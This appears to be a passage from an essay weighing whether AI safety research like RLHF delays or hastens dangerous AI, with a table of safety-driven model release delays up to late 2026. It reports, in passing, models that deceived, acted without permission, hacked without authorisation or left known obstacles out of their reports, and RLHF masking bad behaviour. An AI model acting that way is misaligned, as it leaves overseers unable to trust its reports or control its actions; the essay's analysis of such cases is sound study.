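At first the company deploys nothing because the AI is too dangerous. Safety work makes deployment worthwhile, and the company then keeps increasing the AI's capability. With a legal limit, safety work beyond the second row prevents catastrophes, as we would normally expect.

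Trammell doesn't claim that AI companies behave this way. He expects that risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit, because people take time to respond and gain only so much from taking more risk. A reader added that safety work is purely good as long as companies aren't holding back much, and that in 2024 they weren't. Trammell mostly agreed, but thought there was a good chance that companies would hold back more as AI became more powerful and dangerous. They did hold back more in 2026, so his warning deserves more weight now than when he wrote it.

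### Legibility in degrees

Leaders may also half recognise a problem. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay argued that trying to solve a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. For instance, researchers who build a deceptive model to test a detection method also give executives a concrete example of the problem. Another commenter thought the best time to work on a danger was just after it became legible, because researchers could then run experiments on it. More people would be working on it by then, but each might achieve more.

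A problem can also be legible to one group but not another. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* found a similar idea in a 2023 talk by Shlegeris, who asked how technical research done now could improve a company's alignment plan when it is close to deploying transformative AI. The commenter took this to mean working on problems that companies don't yet see but will recognise by then. Shlegeris's approach works if companies recognise the problems in time. Wei Dai is more pessimistic about that, at least for philosophical problems.

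### Did research on RLHF do harm?

Safety researchers debated this question about RLHF before Wei Dai raised it in general terms. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his part in developing RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano saw RLHF as a step towards solving harder problems. One reason was that if nobody has built RLHF or seen a problem it wouldn't fix, it is hard to persuade anyone to study that problem. On this view, solving a legible problem can make a less legible one visible. Wei Dai accepts that this is possible but would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

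Critics mainly objected that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up progress towards dangerous systems. Christiano replied that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and then to invest faster when they realised their mistake. He said that making AI less useful in order to delay it was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

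The critic who gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success thought the harm was much greater. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of this. That $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of total annual investment in AI, which the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic was even more worried that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, which would make AI harder to regulate.

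Half of the critic's figure is four to eight weeks, while Cotra put the method's head start at about a year. So the work did net harm only if a few extra weeks for every safety problem were worth more than a year's head start on one method. That is possible, especially since the follow-up methods didn't work well on the models of the time. But both estimates are guesses, and neither includes the effects of the race.

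Another objection was that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay worried less about false confidence than about work on legible problems making illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Christiano agreed that RLHF can leave behaviour that looks fine but is bad. However, he expected companies without RLHF to cover up the same problems with cruder fixes, and thought his critics were too optimistic that superficial problems would force anyone to look for deep solutions. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if training AI on human judgements could never work.

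Google's experience with chatbots supports both sides of the argument about waiting. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't release it to the general public, partly because executives feared that wrong or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. This legible problem helped delay a release for well over a year. The success of a competitor's chatbot, ChatGPT, then led Google to begin offering the public a chatbot based on LaMDA in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, although Google's chatbot still made things up.

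### How long companies have waited

The best evidence would come from release decisions. Several companies have delayed models because of safety problems.

| Model | Problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Possible misuse, such as fake news | About nine months for the full version |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Unfinished safety tests | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability | Unknown, but on sale about five weeks after news of the delay |
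| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and acting without permission | Never released; a newer version followed in mid-November |
| Anthropic's latest model, November 2026 | Hacking without authorisation | Six weeks, possibly longer |

OpenAI had a special reason to be careful in 2025, because it can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." The length of the August 2026 delay is unclear because OpenAI had not announced a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

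Companies can also release a model to only some customers. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected companies because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them.

These cases show that leaders do sometimes wait, as Wei Dai assumes, and how solving a problem could end the wait. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that good pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An outsider who helped Anthropic make that progress could help bring the release forward.

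But most of the recent delays lasted weeks. If a company will wait only six weeks for a solution, solving the problem sooner can bring the release forward by at most six weeks, far less than the six months in the example. A problem that nobody knows how to fix might delay a release for longer, or it might lead the company to lower its standards. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, yet the version released in November left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

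Delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay the development of more powerful AI. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI planned to focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. If a company moves its staff straight to the next model, researchers working on illegible problems gain little time.

Companies could help settle the dispute by recording which problem delayed each release, when they fixed it and how soon they released the model afterwards. If releases usually followed within days of a fix, Wei Dai's argument would look much stronger. If companies released models when competitors did, whether or not the fix was ready, solving legible problems would mostly reduce risk. It would also help to know whether a problem that only specialists once worried about had ever stopped a release. Deception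 by AI systems, which mainly concerned the safety community ten years ago, may be an example. It helped persuade OpenAI to abandon a model in September 2026, though that summer's incidents may have done more to convince the company than years of argument.
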